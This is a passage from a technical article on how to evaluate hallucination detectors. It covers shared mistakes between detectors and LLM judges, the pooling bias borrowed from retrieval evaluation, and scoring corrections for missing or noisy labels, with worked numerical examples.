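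Answer length may predict hallucination labels partly because longer answers contain more errors, as they did in RAGTruth. But some of its success may come from the labels themselves, because LLM judges also disagree with people more often about long answers. Janiak and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations, since the same judge labelled all the long answers. Developers can still use length as a simple baseline, because a detector that can't beat it on a benchmark hasn't yet been shown to recognise hallucinations.

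### When a model declines to answer

The three studies also treat "I don't know" differently. Valjakka and colleagues count it as correct because it makes no false claim, Janiak and colleagues count it as a hallucination, and Li and colleagues leave it out of the scoring.

The choice matters most for detectors that measure a model's uncertainty. A model that declines to answer is often unsure, so its varied wording or low confidence may produce a high hallucination score. That score counts as a success in Janiak and colleagues' experiment and as a false alarm under Valjakka and colleagues' rule. Published results for the same detector could differ partly because of this choice, particularly if the tested model often declines.

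### When faithfulness is the right test

Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. A summary of the Ebola article shouldn't name the vaccine's maker if the article doesn't, even if the name is right, because readers will assume it came from the article. An employee who asks a company's chatbot about parental leave needs to know what the company's policy says, and a true statement about leave at other companies could mislead them.

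In these tasks, the source document should contain everything the response needs. A short answer key, such as a list containing only "2019", is not meant to do this, so a faithfulness benchmark should compare responses with the document the model received.

OpenHalDet uses one set of labelling rules for both kinds of task. For some datasets, its judge also receives a list of known wrong answers. Under its prompt, the judge should label a response as correct if it matches an accepted answer, and as a hallucination if it matches a known wrong answer or "introduces fabricated facts". These rules conflict when a correct answer is followed by an invented detail. They also don't cover a correct answer that is missing from the accepted answers, so the judge has to decide for itself in that case. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues write that a response also counts as a hallucination if it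 adds unsupported content, which is closer to the faithfulness definition.

They concede that correct responses missing from the references may be hard to label, and that the labels are not "a final human-certified factuality judgment". Using one judge and one set of answers still makes their comparison of 16 detectors more consistent than a collection of scores from separate papers. But on the open-ended questions, a high AUROC means a detector predicts GPT-4o-mini's labels well. To find out how well it predicts factual errors, someone would have to label a sample of the answers by hand and use those labels to check or correct the judge.

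## When the detector and the label source make the same mistakes

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 300 of which contain a hallucination, and an LLM judge supplies the reference labels. The judge flags 240 of the 300 hallucinations and 70 of the 700 clean answers, so 87% of its labels are right. The best judges in Valjakka and colleagues' study agreed with the human annotator about as often.

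Two detectors are as good as the judge. Each flags 240 hallucinations and 70 clean answers, for a true F1 of 0.79. The matching detector flags the same 310 answers as the judge. The independent detector makes as many mistakes, but they coincide with the judge's only by chance, so the judge flagged only 199 of that detector's 310 answers. The table also includes a perfect detector and one that is better than the judge but not perfect. The latter flags 270 hallucinations and 35 clean answers, and its mistakes are also independent of the judge's.

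| | F1 on the judge's labels | True F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching detector | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Independent detector | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Better detector | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Perfect detector | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The labels are 87% accurate in every row. They rank the last three detectors correctly but put the matching detector above a perfect one. The matching and independent detectors each make 130 mistakes. A detector with the same record that shared only half of its mistakes with the judge would score 0.79, the same as the perfect detector.

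Shared mistakes can inflate a detector's score less when the judge is more accurate. If the judge were wrong about only 2% of the hallucinations and 2% of the clean answers, a detector that flags 240 hallucinations and 70 clean answers could score at most 0.82. A detector with the same counts, but with mistakes independent of the judge's, would score 0.77. Measuring a judge's accuracy therefore puts an upper bound on the bias, but it doesn't show which detectors benefit.

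### How mistakes come to be shared

The most direct way for a detector and its label source to share mistakes is for one model to serve as both. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent in retrieval with eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder the results of a first search. Each re-ranker also acted as a relevance judge and scored nine systems: a keyword search, and the same search reordered by each of the eight. The judges rated their own re-ranker highest, then others from the same family, then the rest.

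Good agreement with people did not rule out this preference. Meng and colleagues used one of the re-rankers, Rank1-14B, to label documents from a 2022 TREC track. The ranking of submitted systems based on these labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.94 with the ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.91 for a well-regarded judge based on GPT-4o.

Training a detector on a judge's labels has a similar effect, because the detector learns to predict those labels, including any consistent mistakes. Testing the detector on new texts doesn't reveal these mistakes if the same judge labelled those texts too. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes the same problem in retrieval, where a system trained on an LLM's labels learns to return whatever the LLM labels relevant.

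Shared evidence can mislead two unrelated models. Suppose a news article misprints the year of the Ebola vaccine's approval as 2009. If the detector and the judge both rely on that article in a benchmark meant to test factual correctness, both will accept the wrong year.

A shared prompt can also have this effect, since it gives both models the same rule for borderline cases. But if the detector and the label source are the same model, rewording the prompt for one of them does little to make their verdicts independent. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 LLM judges whether each of 250 statements was factually correct, using two wordings of the question. Depending on the judge, the two verdicts matched on 79% to 98% of the statements.

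### Answer length as a shared cue

A detector and a label source can also make the same mistakes because both respond to a feature of the text unrelated to its truth. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues studied this problem in detectors that measure a model's uncertainty (*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, 2025).

The main concern is labelling mistakes that are linked to a detector's scores, since random ones only pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose the label source tends to label as correct the hallucinations that the detector scores low, and to label as hallucinations the correct answers that it scores high. Each wrong label then agrees with the detector, so the evaluation counts the detector's mistake as a success.

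Santilli and colleagues conclude that shared mistakes make the measured AUROC higher than the true one, but this holds only if their effect outweighs the general tendency of label errors to move the AUROC towards 0.5. Even a weak correlation between the detector's mistakes and the label source's gives the detector an advantage over equally good detectors whose mistakes are independent of the label source's.

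The detector isn't given the labels and the label source isn't given the detector's scores, so any link between their mistakes has to come from the question or the answer. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words may be one such link, because they can make a model less certain of its answer and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. Both the detector and the label source can then mark a correct answer as wrong.

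They tested answer length as the cue. One common detector multiplies together the probabilities the model gave each token of its answer, and treats a low product as a sign of hallucination. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for a five-token answer and 0.12 for a 20-token one, so the longer answer is more likely to be flagged. ROUGE-L also penalises long answers, so it tends to agree with this detector that they are wrong, whether or not they are.

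The researchers scored eight uncertainty methods with seven label sources, using four models and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the methods changed with the label source. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as the uncertainty methods when the labels came from metrics such as ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but came last when the labels came from LLM judges.

Four annotators also assessed each of 450 answers. The LLM judges agreed most closely with the annotators, and Santilli and colleagues recommend using such judges where possible. Janiak and colleagues' results are less reassuring, since length remained a good detector on their LLM judge's labels. But they measured length across several sampled answers, not just the answer being scored.

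Santilli and colleagues also warn that an LLM judge could favour any detector that uses the same model. They expect the effect to be modest because judges make relatively few mistakes. That is reasonable for a judge that is 98% accurate, as in the example above, but not for one that is 87% accurate.

### Search systems scored by their own component

Retrieval researchers have tested what happens when a system includes the same judge that scores it. UMBRELA prompts GPT-4o to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Upadhyay and colleagues used it to score the systems submitted to a 2024 TREC track, and the resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the ranking from human labels. They concluded that UMBRELA could replace the human judges.

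Clarke and Dietz (2024) dispute this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They point out that tau was only 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which are the ones researchers most need to tell apart. A team that included Clarke had also submitted a run designed to exploit automatic scoring. The team collected the top documents from 15 preliminary searches and ordered them mainly by GPT-4o's judgments. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels.

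Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team added UMBRELA as a final step. They reordered each system's results by the labels UMBRELA had produced for the track, and scored the new rankings on those same labels. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95, but on human labels they scored only 0.68 to 0.72. Tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where the two sets of labels put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders.

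Part of the fall in tau may be due to chance. Reordering made the best systems nearly equal, and people had judged only 27 queries, so a few different judgments could easily change their order. But chance doesn't explain twelve nearly perfect scores. The reordering also improved the systems' scores on human labels. UMBRELA is therefore a good component for a search system, but its labels can't measure the quality of a system that uses it.

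Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) found "little to no" such bias in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*. They had GPT-4 and a smaller model, T5, write queries, and had GPT-4 judge the documents. They then ranked 31 systems on this collection and on real queries with human labels, and the two rankings had a tau of 0.86. Every type of system scored higher on the synthetic collection, but plots of the scores showed little or no bias towards systems based on GPT-4 or T5.

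*SynDL* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label 637,063 query-passage pairs and found that GPT-based systems did not rise in the ranking. This is weak evidence against bias, because the five best systems on human labels all prompted an LLM and so had no room to rise as a group. The same five systems took the top five places on GPT-4's labels.

A later analysis of the same 2023 TREC systems did find a bias. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to each system's score on each query, with separate terms for the judge, the type of system and the combination of the two. Using GPT-4 as the judge raised MAP, and GPT-based systems gained a further 0.032 (p = 0.006). Their extra gain in nDCG was 0.018, which could be chance, and systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.027 in MAP. The researchers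 tested 16 such combinations across the two metrics, so one p-value of 0.006 is suggestive but not conclusive. They think the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems.

These results differ mainly because some systems had more in common with the judge than others. Clarke and Dietz's reordered systems used the same labels that scored them, as the matching detector did. The GPT-based systems in the other studies used their own prompts and often other components, so they probably shared far fewer of the judge's mistakes. The methods also differed in sensitivity. A gain of 0.03 that shows up across thousands of scores for individual queries is easy to miss in a plot of 31 average scores.

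Detectors that prompt an LLM are closer to Clarke and Dietz's case because the detector and the judge do almost the same job on the same text. For example, Chen and colleagues' prompted detector scored far better on labels from nearly the same prompt than on human labels. A detector that measures a model's uncertainty has less in common with an LLM judge, so using the judge's labels may make it look worse than it should relative to prompted detectors.

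### Using several judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether judges from different companies cancel out one another's mistakes, using nine LLMs from seven families. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to judging faithfulness. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

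If r is the average correlation between the judges' mistakes, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli measured r at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. However many judges with this correlation someone adds, the total can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli would have expected about 0.02% to be wrong if the mistakes had been independent.

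Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not share. But the judges' mistakes were also correlated on the clearer items, where at least 80% of people agreed. On those items, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.67 independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. The average correlation was 0.39 for judges from different families and about 0.44 for judges from the same one. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60. In the example of 1,000 answers, a detector whose mistakes had a correlation of 0.39 with the judge's would score 0.78 on the judge's labels. At 0.60 it would score 0.85, which is higher than the perfect detector's score.

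Later studies found more benefit from panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used LLMs to check labels for online shopping products. Its panel of 21 model-prompt pairings was worth about 2.6 independent votes, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. That panel was more accurate than any of its members, whereas in Kohli's experiment the best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset.

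Weighting the votes doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli tried a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and accuracy on the main dataset fell to 70.7%. When judges make the same error, such a method can treat their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

Voting among a panel of LLM judges removes mistakes that only one judge makes, so it should reduce the advantage of a detector built on one of the panel's members. But voting keeps the mistakes that most LLMs make, so even a more accurate panel could still favour prompted LLMs over detectors that work in some other way.

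### Human labels for some models, LLM labels for others

Some benchmarks mix label sources. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) built a detector of the same name that looks for signs of hallucination in a model's attention, the weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. They wanted to test it on responses from six models, but RAGTruth had human labels for only three of them (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B). For the other three (Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), they generated new responses and had Qwen2.5-32B mark the hallucinated spans.

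They checked 90 of the new responses, in which Qwen had marked 220 spans. Most of the mistakes were supported statements that Qwen had marked as hallucinated, especially in answers and business overviews. In one case, it marked a restaurant's location in Santa Barbara as unsupported although the record named the city. They reported few missed hallucinations, but they could see Qwen's spans and explanations as they checked, which may have drawn their attention away from unmarked text.

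Qwen marks some clean text as hallucinated, and RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations, so the two halves of the dataset probably have opposite faults. Qwen marked an average of 1.85 spans per answer or summary that the researchers checked, whereas RAGTruth's annotators marked 0.43. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the responses came from different models.

For each test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and scored it on the sixth. Averaging their results by label source gives these AUROCs for the better version of LEMON and the strongest alternative, which uses each token's probability.

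| | Human labels | Qwen2.5-32B labels |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.59 | 0.60 |

LEMON learned partly from Qwen's labels, so shared mistakes could have inflated its scores in the right-hand column. The table shows no sign of this, since LEMON's lead is larger on human labels. But the human labels and Qwen's labels cover responses written by different models, so the difference in lead could come from the labels or the responses. Using Qwen2.5-32B to label the responses that already have human labels would separate the two causes without new human annotation.

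### Comparing rankings across label sources

Any benchmark builder can make a similar comparison, in which the responses stay the same and only the labels change.

1. List the model, prompt, evidence and training labels behind every detector and every label source.
2. Label all the responses with judges from at least three families, and score and rank every detector on each set of labels.
3. Have people label a random subset of the responses without seeing any judge's labels. On that subset, score the detectors again with the human labels and with each judge's.
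4. For each judge, compare the change in score between its labels and the human ones for detectors that share something with it and for detectors that don't.

As in the leave-one-out test, resampling the responses helps rule out chance differences. Retrieval researchers already have the data for such a comparison. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) released 42 sets of LLM labels for the same human-judged documents and compared the system rankings each set produced. Many sets gave similar rankings but different absolute scores.

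In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose the detectors were scored against labels from a second judge with the same accuracy but independent mistakes. The matching detector's F1 would fall from 1.00 to 0.64, and the independent detector's would stay at 0.64. Against human labels, if those were correct, both would score 0.79.

A more direct test is to count how many of the judge's mistakes each detector repeats on the human subset. Among 200 randomly chosen answers, people would disagree with the first judge on about 26. The matching detector would repeat all of these mistakes, and the independent detector would repeat about four. Some answers are hard for every detector, so a few shared mistakes prove little. But a detector that repeats many more of the judge's mistakes than equally accurate detectors do is probably getting credit for them.

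If a detector ranks much higher only on labels from its own model's family, the builder can leave those labels out when scoring it. If the rankings based on different LLM judges' labels resemble one another but differ from the ranking based on human labels, adding another LLM judge probably won't help. The builder should instead rank the detectors on human labels or use the human labels to correct the judges' labels.

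## Scoring methods that allow for missing labels

A developer who can't pay for more human judgments can still change how the score is calculated from the existing labels. In the pooling example, detector C flagged 80 sections. Judges had already confirmed 53 of them as errors while reviewing the flags from annotators A and B, and nobody had judged the other 27. Of those 27, 17 are errors and 10 are clean, but the pooled labels don't show this.

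| Treatment of the 27 unjudged flags | C's precision |
|---|---|
| Count them as clean | 53/80 = 66% |
| Leave them out | 53/53 = 100% |
| Count them as errors | 80/80 = 100% |
| Truth | 70/80 = 87.5% |

Researchers developed most of the methods below for search engines or for classifiers in general, so the case for using them on hallucination detectors rests on analogy. However, one method, the correction for an LLM judge's known error rates, can be tested with the human labels that Valjakka and colleagues collected.

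### Leaving out unjudged items

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref, short for binary preference. It compares documents that judges found relevant with documents that judges found not relevant, and ignores all others. For a detector, the comparison is between confirmed errors and sections that judges confirmed as clean. Let R be the number of confirmed errors, N the number of confirmed clean sections, and n the number of confirmed clean sections that the detector ranks above a given error. In its later, standard form, bpref is the average over all confirmed errors of

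1 − min(n, R) / min(N, R).

If N is no larger than R, each term is 1 − n/N, the share of clean sections that the detector ranks below that error. The average of these terms is the share of error–clean pairs that the detector puts in the right order. This equals AUROC on only the judged sections, as long as the detector scores every section and there are no ties. If N is larger than R, bpref uses only the R highest-scoring clean sections, so it is AUROC without the easier clean sections.

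Suppose a detector ranks four confirmed errors (E) and two clean sections (C) in the order E, E, C, E, C, E. The four errors contribute terms of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average to a bpref of 0.625. This equals the fraction of error-clean pairs in the right order, five of eight. The 2004 formula divided by the number of errors, R, even when the number of clean sections, N, was smaller. It would give 0.81 here, and 0.5 to a detector that ranked both clean sections first.

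Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by randomly deleting the same share of relevant and non-relevant judgments for each topic in three TREC collections. On TREC-8, they ranked 124 runs by a variant of bpref, and Kendall's tau with the original ranking stayed above 0.9 until only a quarter of the judgments were left. On the noisiest collection, it stayed above 0.9 until about half were left. Rankings by MAP changed after fewer deletions.

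In real pools, judgments aren't missing at random. Buckley and Voorhees say that for bpref to be valid, a relevant document at any given rank in a system's results must be as likely to be in the pool as a non-relevant one at that rank. They warn that a good system that finds documents for new reasons could break this condition.

In 2007, the retrieval researcher Tetsuya Sakai simplified the idea by deleting the unjudged documents from each ranking and computing ordinary measures on the remaining "condensed list". If a ranking has an unjudged document first, a non-relevant one second and a relevant one third, the relevant one moves up to second place, and the precision at that point rises from 1/3 to 1/2. When relevance judgments were removed at random, measures computed on condensed lists were more robust than bpref.

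Sakai (2008), in *Comparing metrics across TREC and NTCIR*, found that condensed lists, which delete unjudged documents before scoring, tend to overrate systems that didn't contribute to the pool, whereas ordinary scoring underrates them. These systems return many unjudged documents, and deleting those moves the known relevant documents up the list. In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, Sakai (2009) concluded that condensed lists are not necessarily better than ordinary scoring when the judgments favour particular systems.

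The problem is worse for detectors, because a pool of flagged text contains hardly any ordinary clean text. The example pool has 76 confirmed errors and 12 clean sections, all of which A or B flagged by mistake. If each detector gives one score to everything it flags and a lower one to everything else, A and C both have a true AUROC of 0.84. On the judged sections alone, C gets 0.85 but A gets 0.54, barely better than guessing, because A flagged 10 of the 12 clean sections. Counting unjudged sections as clean would give A 0.96 and C 0.83. Leaving out the unjudged sections therefore replaces a bias against C with a larger one against A.

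Leaving out everything unmarked is even less useful when annotators have only marked errors and no one has confirmed any section as clean. Every detector that finds at least one marked error then gets a precision of 100%.

### Best and worst cases

A developer can also report the range of scores that the missing judgments allow. Rank-biased precision (RBP), which Moffat and Zobel (2008) introduced in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, suits this approach. It assumes that a reader who has looked at one search result goes on to the next with probability p. With g = 1 for a relevant document and 0 for any other, a ranking scores

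RBP = (1 − p) × the sum of g × p^(rank − 1) over all ranks.

The residual is what the unjudged documents would add to the score if they were all relevant. With p at 0.8, an unjudged document in second place adds 0.16 to the residual and one in tenth place adds about 0.03. If the existing judgments are right, the true score lies between the RBP from the known relevant documents and that RBP plus the residual.

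These bounds hold because the formula doesn't depend on the total number of relevant documents, and neither does precision. C's residual is 27/80, or 34 percentage points, so its precision lies between 66% and 100%. A's 87.5% falls inside that range, so the bounds don't rank either detector above the other, which is the right result because the two are equally good.

Recall depends on the total number of errors, so the simple bounds can be wrong. Judges have reviewed all of A's flags, leaving none to count as either clean or errors, so both bounds on its recall are 70/76, or 92%. Its true recall is 70%. A guaranteed lower bound has to allow for all 912 unjudged sections being errors, which would put A's recall at 7%. The resulting range of 7% to 92% is correct but too wide to be useful.

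*Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem for nDCG, which compares a ranking with the best possible one. In one example, a system returns a slightly relevant document followed by an unjudged one. Counting the unjudged document as not relevant gives a supposed lower bound of 1.00. If that document is actually the more relevant of the two, the system has ranked them in the wrong order and its true score is 0.80.

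They also measured how often bounds are enough to rank one run above another. On a collection of about 700 million web pages, they removed the documents that only one research group had retrieved, computed bounds for that group's runs, and compared them topic by topic with the scores of other runs. When the bounds ranked one run above another, they were right 99.8% of the time, but they recovered only 55% of the true orderings.

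*Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* (Park, 2016) narrows the range by assuming that every unjudged document has the same probability of being relevant. If each of C's unjudged flags has a 50% chance of being an error, C's expected precision is 83%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That standard deviation is misleadingly small because nobody knows the probability. At 20%, the expected precision would be 73%, and at 90% it would be 97%.

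### Estimating the missing judgments

Fröbe and colleagues estimate that probability from the existing judgments. They draw a random relevance grade for each unjudged document in a system's top ten. The draws come from the average of two grade distributions, one for the whole pool and one for the system's own judged documents. They repeat this, usually 1,000 times, and take the most common score as their estimate. This is a form of bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly drawing at random from the data.

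On TREC-COVID, three neural search models returned many unjudged documents, which researchers later had people judge. The table gives nDCG@10 before and after the added judgments.

| Model | Unjudged in top ten | Unjudged counted as not relevant | Condensed list | Bootstrapping | After new judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
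| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |

The comparison run, the best from the first round of TREC-COVID, scored 0.679. After the new judgments, ANCE and ColBERT were clearly better than this run and TAS-B was clearly worse. Ordinary scoring put ANCE below the run and ColBERT level with it, while condensed lists put TAS-B above it. Only bootstrapping got all three comparisons right, although it overestimated TAS-B's score by 0.078.

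Bootstrapping's advantage was less consistent on the three collections where Fröbe and colleagues simulated missing judgments. Its average tau with the true ranking was 0.83, compared with 0.80 for ordinary scoring and 0.77 for condensed lists, but on one collection ordinary scoring reached 0.82 and bootstrapping only 0.72. Counting unjudged documents as not relevant worked especially well on an older news collection, where only 4% of the unjudged documents were relevant. Counting a detector's unmatched flags as wrong works less well, since medical experts who reviewed GPT-5's unmatched flags in MedExpert upheld 78% of them.

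Bootstrapping would overrate C. Errors make up 86% of the pool and 100% of C's judged flags, so bootstrapping would count each unjudged flag as an error with 93% probability and put C's precision at about 98%. In fact, 63% of C's unjudged flags are errors. A flag that another detector or an annotator also raised is more likely to be right than one that nobody else raised, so judged flags are a poor guide to unjudged ones.

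Another option is to predict each missing label from the item's content. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) trained a classifier on the judged documents and used it to label the rest. Nelson and colleagues have an LLM judge every document that a new system adds. They report that this removed all 19 ranking errors that arose from treating one family's unique documents as not relevant. But the LLM's own labels had defined the correct ranking, so restoring them was bound to remove the errors. The nDCG@10 rankings based on LLM labels had a tau of 0.56 with those based on human labels on TREC-COVID, and about 0.8 on the other three datasets.

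For hallucination detectors, predicted labels bring back the problem of shared mistakes. If C is a prompt for GPT-5 and GPT-5 also fills in the labels for C's 27 flags, it will probably label most of them as errors whether or not they are.

### Adding back the average loss

A leave-one-out test measures how much each contributing system's score falls when the labels for items that only it found are removed. Webber and Park (2009), in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*, describe a correction that adds the average loss to the score of any new system. They object to it because it assumes that the new system resembles the contributing ones.

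With the example's labels, omitting A lowers A's precision by 70 points, from 87.5% to 17.5%, and omitting B leaves B's precision unchanged. The average loss is 35 points. Adding that to C's 66% gives 101%, which is impossible. C's real loss is 21 points, and neither A's loss nor B's is a good estimate of it.

Larger pools give more stable averages but don't help an unusual system. Without its unique documents, the AQUAINT run sab05ror1 scores 0.202 instead of 0.266. Correcting for the average loss would raise the lower score to 0.209, which recovers about a tenth of the gap. The losses also vary between datasets, as Nelson and colleagues found, so a correction from one may not fit another.

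*The Solitude of Relevant Documents in the Pool* (2016) helps explain why averages work badly. Across TREC runs, the probability of adding new relevant documents to a pool follows a log-normal distribution, in which most runs add few and a small number add many. The average therefore overcorrects a typical run and undercorrects an exceptional one. The paper uses the distribution as a starting estimate for a new run, which corrected precision more accurately than any earlier method on 15 test collections. The pattern applies to pools that take the same number of documents from each run. Detectors contribute as many sections as they flag, so their distribution could differ.

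Other corrections use more information about the new system. Lipani, Lupu and Hanbury (2015), in *Splitting Water*, merge its results with those of each pooled run and measure the effect. They also compute an indicator of whether the system needs correcting, which helps to identify a good run whose pool came from very different systems. Their method reduced errors in scores and rankings on 15 TREC collections. Precision and recall need separate treatment. Lipani (2018), in *On Biases in Information retrieval models and evaluation*, corrects precision by comparing the new system with the pooled runs, and recall by simulating the absence of pooled runs. *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?* (2017) adjusts scores topic by topic, because some topics have many more relevant documents than others.

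None of these adjustments shows which of C's unjudged flags are right. Webber and Park's solution requires new judgments, but only for some topics. Judges assess every system fully on a common set of topics, and the bias they find there is used to correct scores on the rest. Suppose judges reviewed C's flags in a random fifth of the texts. They would see about 16 flags, five of them previously unjudged, and would confirm three or four of those five. That implies a loss of about 21 points of precision, which is correct. But with so few flags, the estimate is unreliable. If judges happened to confirm all five, C's adjusted precision would be 97.5%.

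### Treating unmarked text as unlabelled

The methods so far need a record of which items annotators judged, but many hallucination datasets record only the errors that annotators marked. Methods for positive-unlabelled data treat an unmarked section as unknown instead of clean, and correct the score using c, the share of all errors that annotators marked.

The simplest correction divides measured precision by c. With the annotators' marks alone, c is 0.2, so A's 17.5% becomes 87.5%, its true precision. Jain, White and Radivojac's approach gives the same result using π, the true share of errors. Precision equals π times recall, divided by the share of sections the detector flags. For A, this is 0.1 × 0.70 / 0.08, or 87.5%.

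Dividing B's 90% by c gives 450%, which is impossible, so the assumption of random marking must be false for B. The errors B detects are the ones that annotators also noticed. An impossible AUROC can reveal a similar problem. The earlier detector that recognised only the 20 obvious errors had a measured AUROC of 1.0, and reversing Menon and colleagues' formula gives a "true" AUROC of 1.04.

A result can look plausible even when the assumption is false. If annotators had marked only 7 of the 70 errors A found, its corrected precision would be 44%, which is half the true value.

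The correction also needs a value for c. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) estimates it by training a model to predict which items have labels and averaging the model's output on held-out labelled items. If errors are marked at random, the model's ideal output for an item is c times the probability, given its text, that the item is an error. The average therefore equals c only if every marked section is clearly an error from its text. If that probability averages 0.8 over the held-out labelled items, the method estimates c as 0.16 instead of 0.2, and A's corrected precision becomes 109%.

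A second human reading is a more direct source for c, but it usually gives only an upper limit. Dividing by a value that is too high gives a precision that is too low, so the result would be a cautious estimate if marking were random.

A single c is the wrong correction when some errors are easier to notice than others. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) proposes a learning method that accounts for the labelling process. The same idea can correct a score by counting each marked error as 1/e errors, where e is the probability that annotators mark an error of that kind.

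Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are obvious and annotators mark 80% of them, while 80 are subtle and annotators mark 5%. They still mark 20 in total (16 obvious and 4 subtle). A detector that flags all 20 obvious errors and 5 clean sections has 16 marked errors among its 25 flags, a measured precision of 64%. Dividing by 0.2, the overall share of errors marked, gives 320%. Weighting each of the 16 marked errors by 1/0.8 gives 20 errors and the correct precision, 80%.

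This works only if someone knows the probabilities, and it becomes unstable when one of them is small. A finds 56 subtle errors, of which annotators would mark about three. Each marked error counts as 20, so one extra mark would raise A's corrected precision by 25 points.

### Correcting for a judge's known error rates

If an LLM judge supplied the labels, its mistakes go in both directions, but researchers can measure how often it makes them. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The usual correction comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Let q be the share of answers that the judge flags, s the share of real hallucinations it flags, and f the share of correct answers it flags by mistake. Then

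true hallucination rate = (q − f) / (s − f).

With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 88.3% of the hallucinations and 15.2% of the correct answers in Valjakka and colleagues' data. If it flagged 30% of another chatbot's answers, the estimated hallucination rate would be (0.300 − 0.152) / (0.883 − 0.152), or about 20%. The estimate is lower than 30% because about 40% of the flags would be on correct answers, and these would outnumber the hallucinations the judge missed.

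The formula divides by the difference between s and f, so the estimate becomes unstable as they get closer and is undefined when they are equal. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the hallucinations but also 76% of the correct answers, a difference of 0.23. It would flag about 81% of the same chatbot's answers. The formula still gives 20%, but an error of one point in q now changes the result by 4.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the correctness prompt. The judge's error rates were measured on 900 answers, and uncertainty about them adds a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 2 for the correctness prompt.

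Even a good judge may have different error rates on different models' answers. We can check this with Valjakka and colleagues' counts by using the judges' error rates on the Llama and Gemma answers to correct their labels for Mistral's. The corrected results can then be compared with those of the human annotator, who found hallucinations in 51% of the Mistral answers.

| Judge, correctness prompt | Share of Mistral answers flagged | After correction | Human labels |
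|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 62% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 58% | 51% |

The correction made both estimates worse. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of the correct answers from Llama and Gemma, but 27% of those from Mistral. Claude wrongly flagged 9% and 16%, respectively. All three models answered the same questions, so changing only the answering model can invalidate the correction. The type of question may also matter, since 72% of the answers to HotpotQA contained a hallucination, compared with about 30% for each of the other two datasets. Anyone who uses the formula should measure the judge's error rates on answers from the model and task they want to evaluate.

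The same formula can correct a detector's precision if q is the share of detector-flagged answers that the judge also flagged. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the judge flagged 80% of the hallucinations and 10% of the clean answers. It also flagged 199 of the 310 answers that the independent detector flagged, or 64%. The corrected precision is (0.64 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 77%, which matches the detector's true precision.

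For the matching detector, the judge agreed with all 310 flags, and the formula gives a precision of 129%. The correction assumes that, among answers with the same true label, the judge makes mistakes equally often on those the detector flags and those it doesn't. A detector that shares the judge's mistakes breaks this assumption. If it shares only some of them, the corrected precision can stay below 100% and still be too high.

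## Choosing which items humans should judge

The scoring corrections all depend on assumptions about text that nobody has judged. A developer who can pay for a few hundred more judgments can replace those assumptions with evidence by having people judge a random sample of that text.

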